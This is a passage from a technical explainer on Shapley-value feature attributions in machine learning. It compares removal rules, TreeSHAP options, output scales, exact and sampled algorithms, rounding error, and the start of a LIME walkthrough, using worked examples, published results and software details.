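All three results are correct. The values (1, 0) explain why the output differs from the output for the input (0, 0). The values (0.5, 0) explain how feeding these two inputs into the model moves its output away from the average. The values (0.25, 0.25) explain how learning each input changes what an observer should expect the model to return. The three columns measure different quantities, so more computing time would not make them agree.

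The gap can be large on real data. In *From Abstract to Actionable*, Xu, Chau and Burden (2025) explained a model's predicted price for a house of 1,360 square feet. The floor area lowered the price by about $97,000 under the marginal rule and by about $316,000 under the conditional rule. Conditional averages are hard to estimate, so part of the gap may be estimation error, but the copied feature shows that the two rules can differ even without such error.

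### The dispute over uniqueness

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this variety leaves the uniqueness result "meaningless". People cite the theorem to justify a Shapley explanation, but it guarantees a unique division only for a game that somebody has already chosen. The same model can be turned into many games, so the theorem does not single out one explanation for the model.

They add that the axioms constrain the game rather than the model, which is what users care about. A user would expect a feature that the model ignores to receive zero. The conditional rule breaks that expectation for *x*₂, and it did so on real data too. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, and the rule also gave credit to the other seven. Someone checking whether a model uses a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that it does.

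Chen and colleagues reply that every version satisfies all the axioms for its own game. In the copied-feature example, the model does not use *x*₂, but *x*₂ is not a dummy in the conditional game because it raises the payoff from 0.5 to 1 when it joins first. Janzing and colleagues resolve the apparent paradox in the same way. Chen and colleagues add that correlated features cause similar trouble in ordinary linear regression, where quite different coefficients can give equally accurate predictions.

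Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about how much the theorem matters. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that their examples do not refute the earlier proofs. Calling the theorem "meaningless" goes too far, because it still shows that only one way of dividing the credit in a given game satisfies the axioms. But a vendor who cites it has justified only how its software divides the credit and still has to justify the removal rule.

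Two of Sundararajan and Najmi's other objections are weaker, one of which concerns linearity. They explain the model *y*² using only the feature *y*, the model *x* using only the feature *x*, and the sum of the two models using both features. The conditional values for *y* in the two separate models then don't add up to its value in the sum. But linearity holds if all three explanations use both features, because *y* then receives 11.25 in the first model, 2 in the second and 13.25 in the sum.

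The other concerns symmetry. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each of which is 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 50%. For the input (2, 2), the first feature receives 0.1 and the second 0.5, although the model treats them identically. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, because the second value is further from its average and so does more to make the output unusual.

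Sundararajan and Najmi propose the baseline rule and prove that it is the only one satisfying a set of axioms about the model itself. This is an improvement, but the user still has to choose the baseline. The result also depends on the choice of axioms. Integrated gradients, which also compares an input with a baseline, has a uniqueness proof from a slightly different list of axioms. For the model (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³, the input (5, 1) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes 180 to *x*₁ and 36 to *x*₂, while the baseline Shapley values are 170 and 46.

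*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is more critical and advises against Shapley-value-based explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the right way to connect a model to a game as controversial.

### The case for each rule

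Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. Those numbers cause the output, regardless of how the real features affect one another. To find the effect of one number, an experimenter would set it and let the others vary as they usually do, without adjusting them to match. Averaging the output over that variation gives the marginal rule. The rule describes the model's functional form (how its output depends on each input) and never credits an input that the model ignores.

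Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested this on a linear model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average applicant's value. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This is weak evidence that the marginal rule is better for applicants. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature is set to the average. The test therefore measured the same quantity that the marginal ranking uses to order features. Applicants also cannot usually change one feature and keep everything related to it fixed.

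A drawback of the marginal rule is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the copied-feature example. A second model, *g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₂, agrees with *f* on every input in the data. The marginal rule gives (0.5, 0) for *f* and (0, 0.5) for *g*, while the conditional rule gives (0.25, 0.25) for both. An engineer who worries that one of the two data feeds may fail needs to know which one the model uses, and only the marginal values show that. The conditional values suit a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about the outcome, since both copies carry the same information.

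The second experiment by Chen and colleagues concerned a scientist of that kind. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, though both did better than chance. The conditional rule helped because it shared credit with relevant genes that the model had dropped. The marginal rule can do about as well when the model itself spreads its weights over correlated genes.

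The conditional rule can also reveal that a model relies on a feature indirectly. Chen and colleagues trained a model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, it received credit even though the model never saw it. An auditor could use the same technique to check whether a lender's model tracks a characteristic that the lender deliberately left out. Sundararajan and Najmi treat such credit as misleading, while Chen and colleagues treat it as useful. It misleads readers who take it to mean that the model uses the feature, but it is useful as a sign that the feature carries information about the model's output.

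The baseline rule makes the comparison explicit. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a lender could choose a baseline of the same age as the rejected applicant, so that all the credit goes to things she could change. Xu and colleagues compare each house with a similar one, as estate agents do. The danger is choosing an arbitrary baseline. Chen and colleagues describe a model in which, with a baseline of zero, being male contributes 0 or −10 to the prediction depending only on whether the data record men as 0 or as 1.

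*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another rule, which also counts the effect one feature has through another. In the copied-feature example, this rule gives (0.5, 0) if *x*₁ causes *x*₂ and (0.25, 0.25) if *x*₂ causes *x*₁. It therefore requires a causal diagram of the features, which few users have.

### TreeSHAP's two options

TreeSHAP, the lender's algorithm for tree models, has two options that compute different quantities. The interventional option uses the marginal rule, while the path-dependent option uses the branch counts stored in the trees. At a split on a present feature, the path-dependent option follows the branch that the applicant would take. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training examples that went down it.

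Lundberg and colleagues presented the path-dependent option as a way to estimate the conditional rule, and Chen and colleagues classify it as a biased estimate of conditional Shapley values. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that the option instead computes the Shapley values of a third game, which depends on how the tree is built. This game approximates neither the marginal nor the conditional game, however large the dataset. The paper gives two trees that return the same output for every input, yet the path-dependent option ranks their features differently.

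A variant of the copied-feature example shows how this happens. Suppose the training data contain 50 examples with *x*₁ = 1 and 50 with *x*₁ = 0, and *x*₂ is a correct copy in all but one of each. Tree A splits on *x*₁ and returns its value. Tree B splits on *x*₂ first, then splits on *x*₁ in both branches and returns the value of *x*₁. Both trees compute *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁. For the input (1, 1), the Shapley values of (*x*₁, *x*₂) are:

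| Rule | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Conditional | (0.26, 0.24) | (0.26, 0.24) |
| Path-dependent | (0.5, 0) | (0.26, 0.24) |

When only *x*₂ is present, the path-dependent option reaches tree A's single split and weights the two branches equally, because half the training examples went each way. It does not use the value *x*₂ = 1, even though that value makes *x*₁ = 1 almost certain. In tree B it first follows the branch for *x*₂ = 1, where 49 of the 50 examples have *x*₁ = 1. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the path dependency problem. The option matches one of the standard rules on each tree in this small example, but in general it matches neither.

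The names don't show these differences. SHAP's documentation describes TreeSHAP as a "fast and exact" method under several possible assumptions about how features depend on one another, but each option is exact only for its own game. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) writes TreeSHAP's game simply as a conditional expectation. The software's default has also changed at least twice. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues gave the path-dependent option as the default. The default later became the interventional option, and then the automatic choice.

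This matters to lenders in the United States, who must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. If income and debt are correlated, changing the option could change which one the letter lists first, even for the same model and applicant.

### Probability or log-odds

The game also depends on which model output *f* represents. A loan model can return log-odds, a probability or a decision to accept or reject, and each output defines a different game even under the same removal rule.

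Suppose a model has one feature, which puts the log-odds of repayment at 0, 2 or 4 with equal chance. For an applicant with log-odds of 2, which is the average, the feature contributes nothing on the log-odds scale. The corresponding probabilities are 50%, 88% and 98%, which average 79%. On the probability scale, the feature therefore contributes about +9 percentage points for the same applicant.

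Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied this effect in models with two independent features, where the marginal and conditional rules give the same values. They found inputs for which a feature's contribution was positive on one scale and negative on another, and inputs for which the most important feature changed with the scale. Explanations of the final decision also change abruptly at the cut-off, so two almost identical applicants on either side of it can receive very different values.

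When a user changes the scale, the software has to compute the individual contributions again. Lundberg and colleagues note that there is no simple way to convert them exactly, although the total converts easily, as the lender's −0.6 did. According to its documentation, SHAP currently offers the probability option only with the interventional rule, so a user who switches from log-odds to probabilities may have to change the removal rule too.

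Even under the default setting, "raw", the scale depends on the model. For a yes-or-no prediction, contributions are in log-odds for an XGBoost model and in probabilities for a scikit-learn random forest. A contribution of 0.3 is therefore 30 percentage points in the random forest. In the XGBoost model, it raises the probability by about 7 points for an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying, and by less for anyone whose chance is already close to 0% or 100%.

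## Algorithms that compute the same Shapley values

Once the lender has chosen a removal rule and an output scale, each prediction has exactly one set of Shapley values. If two algorithms aim at that set and return different numbers, at least one of them is wrong. They may also need different access to the model and take very different amounts of time. A model with three features is enough to show how the main algorithms work:

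*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃

The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), and the removal rule replaces absent features with a baseline of zero. The model returns 2 for the input and 0 for the baseline. *x*₃ always adds 1, while *x*₁ and *x*₂ add 1 only together, so the correct Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 1).

### Exact enumeration

The direct approach is to run the model once for every group of present features and apply the Shapley formula.

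| Present features | None | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂ | *x*₁, *x*₃ | *x*₂, *x*₃ | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

*x*₁ adds nothing to the empty group or to *x*₃ alone. It adds 1 to *x*₂ alone (weight 1/6) and 1 to *x*₂ and *x*₃ together (weight 1/3), so its Shapley value is 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.5.

Enumeration needs only the model's outputs, but *n* features require 2ⁿ model evaluations. That is 8 here, 1,024 for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. At a thousand evaluations per second, thirty features would take about 12 days. The marginal rule with 100 background applications requires 100 times as many evaluations.

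### Sampling the orders

A Shapley value is an average over all the orders in which the features could be added, so averaging over a random sample of orders gives an estimate. For each sampled order, the algorithm starts from the baseline, switches the features to their real values one at a time and credits each with the change it causes in the output. In the order *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₁, the output stays at 0, then rises to 1 and then to 2, so *x*₂ gets 0 and the other two features get 1 each.

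*x*₁ gets 1 if it joins after *x*₂ and 0 if it joins before it, so no single order gives its correct value of 0.5. The average over *m* independent orders has a standard error of 0.5/√*m*, which is 0.05 for 100 orders and 0.025 for 400. The estimate for *x*₃ is exact after one order, because *x*₃ always adds 1.

Chen and colleagues describe two versions of this algorithm. ApproShapley updates every feature's estimate as it goes through an order, so each order takes at most *n* + 1 evaluations. IME draws separate orders for each feature and needs about twice as many evaluations for the same number of contributions. But IME can sample adaptively, stopping early on a feature such as *x*₃, whose contribution never varies, and using the saved evaluations for *x*₁ and *x*₂.

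Antithetic sampling follows each order with its reverse. *x*₁ joins after *x*₂ in exactly one of the two, so each pair of orders gives it 0.5. The estimate is exact for any model whose features interact only in pairs. In the model *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, the last feature to join gets all the credit, so an order and its reverse give half each to the first and last features and nothing to the middle one, while the target is a third each. Pairing still lowers the standard error after two orders to 0.24, compared with 0.33 for two independent orders.

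Multilinear extension sampling draws groups of features instead of orders. It picks a probability *q* between 0 and 1, includes each of the other features with probability *q*, and records what *x*₁ adds to the resulting group. *x*₁ adds 1 whenever *x*₂ is present, so its average contribution is *q* for a given *q*, and 0.5 when averaged over *q* from 0 to 1. Several recent algorithms for trees use the same identity without random sampling.

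### Weighted regression

KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. It looks for one number per feature, such that the numbers of the features in each group *S* add up to something close to the group's payoff *v*(*S*). Each group has the weight

*W*(*S*) = (*n* − 1) / [ *C*(*n*, |*S*|) × |*S*| × (*n* − |*S*|) ]

where *C*(*n*, |*S*|) is the number of groups of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full groups, so the fit has to match those two payoffs exactly. With ten features, a group of one weighs 70 times as much as a group of five.

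With three features, the other six groups all have the same weight, and the best fit is (0.5, 0.5, 1). It predicts 0.5 for *x*₁ alone, where the model returns 0, and 1.5 for *x*₁ and *x*₃ together, where the model returns 1. KernelSHAP does not assume that the model is linear, and its weights ensure that the coefficients equal the Shapley values no matter how poorly the sums fit.

Using every group would take as much computation as enumeration, so KernelSHAP samples them. If it draws only *x*₁ alone and *x*₂ alone, both payoffs are 0, and the fit assigns the whole difference of 2 to *x*₃. If it also draws the complements of those groups, the fit gives the exact Shapley values. Each evaluation contributes to the estimates for all features, which helps when the model is slow.

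LeverageSHAP solves the same regression but samples the groups according to their leverage scores, which measure how strongly each group can affect the fit. FastSHAP trains a separate model to predict the solution. Each later explanation then takes almost no computation, but the training takes a lot, and the results vary from one training run to another.

### Regression-adjusted sampling

Another way to combine regression with sampling uses the linearity axiom. If *h* is a simpler function that approximates the game *v*, then

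*φ*(*v*) = *φ*(*h*) + *φ*(*v* − *h*)

An algorithm can compute the fitted function's Shapley values exactly and use sampling only for the remainder. Suppose the fitted function for the example is 0.9*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃. Its Shapley value for *x*₁ is 0.45, and the remainder is 0.1*x*₁*x*₂. In each random order, *x*₁ contributes 0 or 0.1 to the remainder, instead of 0 or 1 to the original function, so the standard error over *m* sampled orders falls from 0.5/√*m* to 0.05/√*m*.

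*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) applies this idea to a sampler that uses every evaluated group for every feature. On its own, that sampler is noisy because its variance depends on the size of the payoffs, so adding 1,000 to every output would make the estimates much worse without changing the Shapley values. After the adjustment, the variance depends only on how far *h* is from *v*.

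The function *h* can be linear (Linear MSR) or a set of trees (Tree MSR), because fast algorithms can compute the Shapley values of both. Fitting and correcting *h* on the same groups would bias the result, because *h* fits those groups better than others. Witter and colleagues avoid this with cross-fitting. They divide the groups into ten parts, fit *h* on nine, correct it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for the correction.

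### Shortcuts for linear models and trees

An algorithm with access to the model's internals may not need to sample. For a linear model, LinearSHAP multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and its background average. This takes one multiplication per feature and is exact under both the baseline and marginal rules. The formula does not apply to other models. For example, using the slopes of *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃ at (1, 1, 1) as coefficients gives attributions of (1, 1, 1), which add up to 3 instead of 2.

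Interventional TreeSHAP exploits the fact that a tree's output is the value of a single leaf. For one applicant and one baseline, it works as follows:

1. At each split, compare the branch the applicant would take with the branch the baseline would take.
2. If the branches are the same, follow that branch and ignore the feature.
3. If they differ, follow both. On the applicant's branch, mark the feature as one that must be present. On the baseline's branch, mark it as one that must be absent.
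4. If the feature already has a mark, follow only the branch that agrees with the mark.
5. At a leaf with value *c*, let *a* be the number of features that must be present and *b* the number that must be absent. Add *c*(*a* − 1)! *b*!/(*a* + *b*)! to the value of each present feature, and subtract *c* *a*!(*b* − 1)!/(*a* + *b*)! from the value of each absent one.

Each fraction is the share of feature orders in which adding the feature opens or closes the path to that leaf. In the example, one tree could compute the product of *x*₁ and *x*₂ by splitting on *x*₁ and then on *x*₂, and another could split on *x*₃. The first tree's only nonzero leaf requires both *x*₁ and *x*₂ to be present, so each gets 1!0!/2! = 0.5. The corresponding leaf in the second tree gives 1 to *x*₃. The algorithm repeats this for every tree and baseline, then sums the results over the trees and averages them over the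 baselines.

| Algorithm | Access to the model | Main cost per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | Outputs | 2ⁿ evaluations per baseline |
| Sampled orders | Outputs | Up to *n* + 1 evaluations per order and baseline |
| KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP | Outputs | One evaluation per sampled group and baseline, and one regression |
| Linear MSR, Tree MSR | Outputs | One evaluation per sampled group and baseline, and ten fitted functions |
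| LinearSHAP | Coefficients | *n* multiplications |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Splits and leaf values | Proportional to the size of the trees times the number of baselines |

### Chen and colleagues' table of 24 algorithms

A table in Chen and colleagues' survey lists 24 algorithms. One column gives the removal rule, and another gives how the algorithm carries out that rule, for example by averaging over real data or training a model. The strategy column gives how the algorithm avoids evaluating all 2ⁿ groups of features, such as by using random orders, weighted least squares or the structure of a tree. The remaining columns show whether the algorithm is model-agnostic, bias-free and variance-free. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging many runs, and variance is how much the result changes between runs.

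Grouping the entries by removal rule shows which ones share a target.

| Removal rule | Model-agnostic algorithms | Model-specific algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | SGD-Shapley | DeepLIFT, DASP, Shallow ShapNet, Deep ShapNet |
| Marginal | IME, KernelSHAP, multilinear extension sampling, L-Shapley, C-Shapley | LinearSHAP, Interventional TreeSHAP, DeepSHAP |
| Conditional | CES, cohort refinement, generative model, surrogate model, parametric KernelSHAP, nonparametric KernelSHAP, FastSHAP | Correlated LinearSHAP, path-dependent TreeSHAP |
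| None specified | ApproSemivalue, ApproShapley | |

The two entries without a removal rule come from game theory and apply to any game. Most sampling strategies also work with different removal rules, so versions of KernelSHAP appear under two of them. An auditor can check KernelSHAP against Interventional TreeSHAP on a tree model because both use the marginal rule. A disagreement between KernelSHAP and its parametric version would not be evidence about the accuracy of either, because the two use different rules.

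Path-dependent TreeSHAP is a debatable entry in the table because it uses a different game. L-Shapley and C-Shapley are also debatable. They save time by considering only groups of neighbouring features, such as nearby pixels. The table treats them as biased estimates of the Shapley value, but Chen and colleagues also note that they are technically a different way of dividing credit, so their results need not be wrong.

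Eight of the 24 entries are bias-free, and none of them uses the conditional rule. Only LinearSHAP, Interventional TreeSHAP and Shallow ShapNet have neither bias nor variance. Shallow ShapNet does this by restricting the neural network to a single hidden layer with few inputs per unit, which lowers predictive accuracy. Interventional TreeSHAP works on ordinary trees, so Chen and colleagues call its results "fairly remarkable".

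### Sources of error

An algorithm's output can differ from the Shapley values it is meant to compute because it drew too few samples, relied on a false assumption, or had to estimate the removal rule from limited data. More model evaluations reduce only the sampling error.

Sampling error is the easiest to detect, because running the algorithm again gives a different answer. Whether it changes the ranking of features depends on the gaps between their contributions. A standard error of 0.05 would not affect the order of two contributions of −0.9 and −0.2, but it could easily reverse −1.10 and −1.05. Some packages stop sampling once the largest standard error falls below a threshold, and Chen and colleagues suggest stopping only when the ranking is unlikely to change.

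An algorithm that relies on a false assumption can give stable but wrong results. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP use layer-by-layer rules that only approximate Shapley values. DeepLIFT gives the same wrong answer every time, so a user who checks only for stability might prefer it to an unbiased sampler. Correlated LinearSHAP assumes that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, and it converges on the wrong answer if they don't.

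Estimating the removal rule from data is a statistical problem. Interventional TreeSHAP with 100 background applications gives exact Shapley values relative to those 100, so the table lists it as variance-free. But if the lender wants a comparison with all past applicants, the 100 are only a sample, and choosing them adds sampling error.

The conditional rule is harder to estimate because it needs data that match the present features. In an example from Chen and colleagues, few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, and even fewer match on several features at once. An algorithm can accept near matches, assume a distribution, or train a model to predict the output from any subset of features. Chen and colleagues consider trained models the most promising option, but the resulting bias is hard to measure because the true conditional averages are known only for artificial data.

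A correct total does not rule out any of these errors. Estimates from sampled orders always add up to the right total, even when *x*₁ gets 0 or 1 instead of 0.5. Other algorithms divide any gap between the sum of the estimates and the right total evenly among the features at the end. If the estimates are (0.4, 0.5, 1), that step changes them to about (0.43, 0.53, 1.03), which reduces the overall error but makes two correct values wrong.

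### Error against the number of model evaluations

Chen and colleagues compared four sampling strategies and their variants on 100-tree models built with XGBoost, a widely used package for tree ensembles. For one prediction and one baseline per dataset, they computed the exact Shapley values with Interventional TreeSHAP, then ran each estimator 100 times at each sample size.

Antithetic KernelSHAP converged fastest with 10 and 79 features, but with 280 features, the adaptive algorithms that estimate one feature at a time converged fastest. Chen and colleagues suspected that these algorithms benefited from skipping irrelevant features, so they added 100 useless features to the smallest dataset. This slowed every algorithm, but the adaptive ones least. The test was not wholly independent, since two of the survey's four authors invented KernelSHAP and some of the variants were new.

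Witter and colleagues tested their own algorithms on eight datasets, using the baseline rule and 40 model evaluations per feature. They measured the relative squared error, which is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared Shapley values. Its square root is roughly the percentage error.

| Algorithm | Mean relative squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Tree MSR | 0.000135 | 1.2% |
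| LeverageSHAP | 0.000457 | 2.1% |
| Linear MSR | 0.000535 | 2.3% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000876 | 3.0% |
| Permutation SHAP (sampled orders) | 0.00148 | 3.8% |

Tree MSR had the lowest mean error on seven of the eight datasets. LeverageSHAP, from earlier work by Musco and Witter, came second. Linear MSR uses the same regression as LeverageSHAP and adds cross-fitting, which removes the bias, but its average error was 17% higher than LeverageSHAP's.

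The experimental design may favour Tree MSR on the datasets with 30 or more features. Witter and colleagues needed exact answers for those datasets, so they explained random forests, which another set of trees can approximate well. This cannot account for the whole advantage, because Tree MSR's error was also 31 times lower than LeverageSHAP's on the Adult income data, where the explained model was a neural network. With very few evaluations, Tree MSR does worse than KernelSHAP because its trees have too little training data.

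Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, offer a general account of such differences. They show that many estimators behave, apart from a small remainder, as if they computed the exact values of an approximating function and sampled the rest. Witter and colleagues choose that function openly. In KernelSHAP, it is the weighted linear fit, and in the simplest sampled averages it is zero. The mean squared error is then approximately

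*V*/*m*

where *m* is the number of sampled groups, and *V* depends only on how the algorithm draws groups and how well the function fits. In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, a sample size of order *n*(log *n*)⁴ is enough for the approximation to hold for KernelSHAP, and *n*(log *n*)² is enough for LeverageSHAP. Both are far below 2ⁿ, but they leave out constant factors, so they do not tell a user how many evaluations to buy.

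Liu and colleagues used the formula to design an estimator called EASE. It uses 20% of its evaluations for a pilot sample to find the group sizes at which the approximating function fits worst, then draws more groups of those sizes. They tested it on six real-world tasks with up to 200 evaluations per player. In four tasks, the players were the features used in a prediction. In the other two, the players were the 50 US states, and the payoff was the accuracy of a model trained on data from the chosen states.

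The version of EASE with a nearly linear function had the lowest error over most of the range. Its lead was clear on the two state tasks and on image patches but small on the three tables of features, where regression-adjusted sampling came closest. Liu and colleagues had no exact answer for the state tasks, so they measured error against another estimator's result after 200,000 evaluations.

In a controlled comparison on artificial games with 40 players, EASE and regression-adjusted sampling used the same linear function. EASE's advantage was larger when that function captured less of the game. This result supports the explanation that EASE's gains come from better sampling, but it doesn't show how EASE would compare with Tree MSR, whose trees can capture what a linear function misses. In the tasks that Liu and colleagues timed, running the explained model took most of the time, so EASE's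 extra calculations added little to the total.

### Deep trees and rounding error

Several other algorithms are designed to compute exactly the same values as path-dependent TreeSHAP, which fills in absent features from branch counts. TreeSHAP's running time for one tree grows with *LD*², where *L* is the number of leaves and *D* is the depth. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) reports that FastTreeSHAP v2 and Woodelf reduce this to *LD* but first need a preparatory step that takes time exponential in the depth. Linear TreeSHAP also reduces the running time to about *LD*, by treating the calculation as arithmetic on polynomials.

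These algorithms are all mathematically exact, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. In single precision, it stores 10,000,000.3 as 10,000,000, so subtracting 10,000,000 gives 0 instead of 0.3. TreeSHAP loses precision in this way on deep trees because it adds and subtracts very large terms to get a small result. Wettenstein and colleagues increased the depth of trees trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and checked whether the Shapley values still added up to the correct total. TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32.

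Linear TreeSHAP can be numerically inaccurate because it recovers Shapley values by solving equations with a Vandermonde matrix, which greatly amplifies rounding errors. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, report that its error can be up to 10¹⁵ times larger than that of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap. If TreeGrad-Shap is accurate to about 16 digits, an error of that size would leave roughly one correct digit. Li, Yu and Low also replaced the Vandermonde matrix with one that makes the errors less severe, although on deep trees this version can produce numbers too small for the computer to store.

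The paper's title refers to another algorithm, which ranks features by how well they collectively raise or lower the prediction. This algorithm measures something different from Shapley values, so its scores are not estimates of them.

TreeGrad-Shap avoids both problems by using the identity behind multilinear extension sampling. A feature's value is the average, over all probabilities *q*, of what it adds when each other feature is present with probability *q*. For a tree, this contribution is a polynomial in *q*, so the algorithm calculates its average from a few fixed points instead of random draws. Gauss–Legendre quadrature with *k* points is exact for polynomials up to degree 2*k* − 1. For *x*₁ in the example, the polynomial is *q*, so a single point at *q* = 0.5 gives the exact answer.

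If no path through the tree uses more than *d* different features, *d*/2 points (rounded up) are enough for an exact result. Quadrature-TreeSHAP uses 8 points for every tree, which guarantees an exact result for up to 16 features per path. The hardest test model had paths with up to 48 features, which in theory require 24 points, but Wettenstein and colleagues found no practical improvement beyond 8 because the remaining error was already too small to show up in single precision. However, their test measured the sum of the Shapley values, which can be correct even if individual values are wrong.

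Wettenstein and colleagues timed their algorithm against TreeSHAP on 12 XGBoost models, explaining 1,000 predictions from each model. On an ordinary processor, their algorithm was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast, with a median of 3.84. The gain was largest on the model with the deepest trees and smallest on a model of ten shallow trees, which both algorithms explained in about 0.003 seconds.

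*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) extends the technique beyond trees to other models built from products of one-feature functions, including some survival models used in medicine. The user sets an error limit, and the algorithm calculates how many points are enough to meet it. On a survival model with 396,065 features, the exact calculation needed 198,033 points and about five minutes on a graphics processor per explanation. Allowing an error of one millionth cut the average time to 0.36 seconds. The error guarantee assumes exact arithmetic and a fixed background dataset, so it doesn't cover rounding or the error from using a sample of past cases. The algorithm reduces the risk of numerical overflow by adding logarithms instead of multiplying thousands of factors.

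The three algorithms are more similar than their names suggest. Wettenstein and colleagues say that their algorithm is algebraically equivalent to TreeGrad-Shap for ordinary Shapley values, and Mohammadi and colleagues say that theirs evaluates the same expressions at the same points when applied to path-dependent trees. The algorithms differ mainly in how they choose the number of points, which models they cover and how efficiently their software runs.

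### The same algorithm in different software

The timings from Wettenstein and colleagues also show how much speed depends on the implementation. GPUTreeSHAP implements TreeSHAP for graphics processors. The table gives the time in seconds for 1,000 explanations.

| Model | TreeSHAP, ordinary processor | TreeSHAP, graphics processor | Quadrature-TreeSHAP, ordinary processor | Quadrature-TreeSHAP, graphics processor |
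|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 10 trees, depth 6 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Adult, 1,000 trees, depth 16 | 7.842 | 1.615 | 1.308 | 0.602 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10,000 trees, depth 16 | 51.800 | 14.140 | 5.639 | 2.431 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 trees, depth 52 | 8.299 | Not supported | 0.783 | 0.372 |

On the larger Adult model, moving TreeSHAP to a GPU made it 4.9 times as fast, while changing the algorithm on the CPU made it 6 times as fast. On the small Adult model, TreeSHAP took more than twice as long on the GPU. A benchmark that ran one algorithm on each type of hardware could not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the hardware. The missing entry also reflects a limit of the GPUTreeSHAP software, which does not accept trees deeper than 32, although the TreeSHAP algorithm has no such limit.

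The name of a package does not always identify the code that runs. To compute path-dependent values for an XGBoost model, shap's `TreeExplainer` calls XGBoost's own implementation and returns the result. Wettenstein and colleagues have merged the CPU version of Quadrature-TreeSHAP into XGBoost, where it will replace TreeSHAP in the release after 3.2.0. A lender that upgrades XGBoost but not shap will therefore use a different algorithm to compute the same values, without changing any of its own code.

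## Feature importance from local linear models, gradients and replacement

The lender can swap one exact Shapley algorithm for another and get the same values, apart from rounding. Other popular ways of scoring features don't guarantee this, because settings that look like technical details often determine what the scores measure. Some of these other methods fit a simple model near the input, some use the slope of the model's output, and some replace or remove a feature and record what changes.

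### LIME step by step

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* It works as follows:

1. Translate the input into interpretable features, each of which is on (1) or off (0). In a text, a feature can be the presence of a word, and in an image, a patch of similar pixels. For a loan applicant, it can be a range, such as "debt between 20,000 and 40,000".
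2. Switch off a random selection of features, translate the result back into an input the model accepts, and run the model on it. Repeat this, say, 5,000 times.
3. Give each altered input a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
4. Choose a small number of features, *K*, and fit a weighted linear model to the outputs. Its coefficients are the importance scores.

The fitted model *g* is meant to minimise

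*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + Ω(*g*), where *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) = Σ *π*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]²

Here *z* is an altered input, and *z*′ is the same input written as a list of ones and zeros. The penalty Ω is infinite if *g* uses more than *K* features. The weight is *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance between *z* and the original input, and *σ* is the width of the neighbourhood. Finding the best *K* features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso and then fits their weights by least squares.

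A case with two features is small enough to solve exactly. Suppose the loan model returns these probabilities of repayment when LIME leaves the applicant's debt and income in their original ranges or moves them elsewhere:

| Debt in original range? | Income in original range? | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 70% |
| No | Yes | 60% |
| Yes | No | 40% |
| No | No | 70% |

Keeping the debt in its range raises the probability by 10 points if the income stays the same, but lowers it by 30 points if the income has moved. A linear model has only one coefficient for debt, so it has to average the two effects, and the width determines how much each one counts. If LIME generates all four cases equally often and measures distance by the square root of the number of changed features, the results are:

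| Width *σ* | Score for debt | Score for income |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −9.6 points | +10.4 points |
| 0.8 | +3.1 points | +23.1 points |

Debt counts against the applicant with the wide neighbourhood and in her favour with the narrow one, and neither result contains any sampling error.

### The width of the neighbourhood

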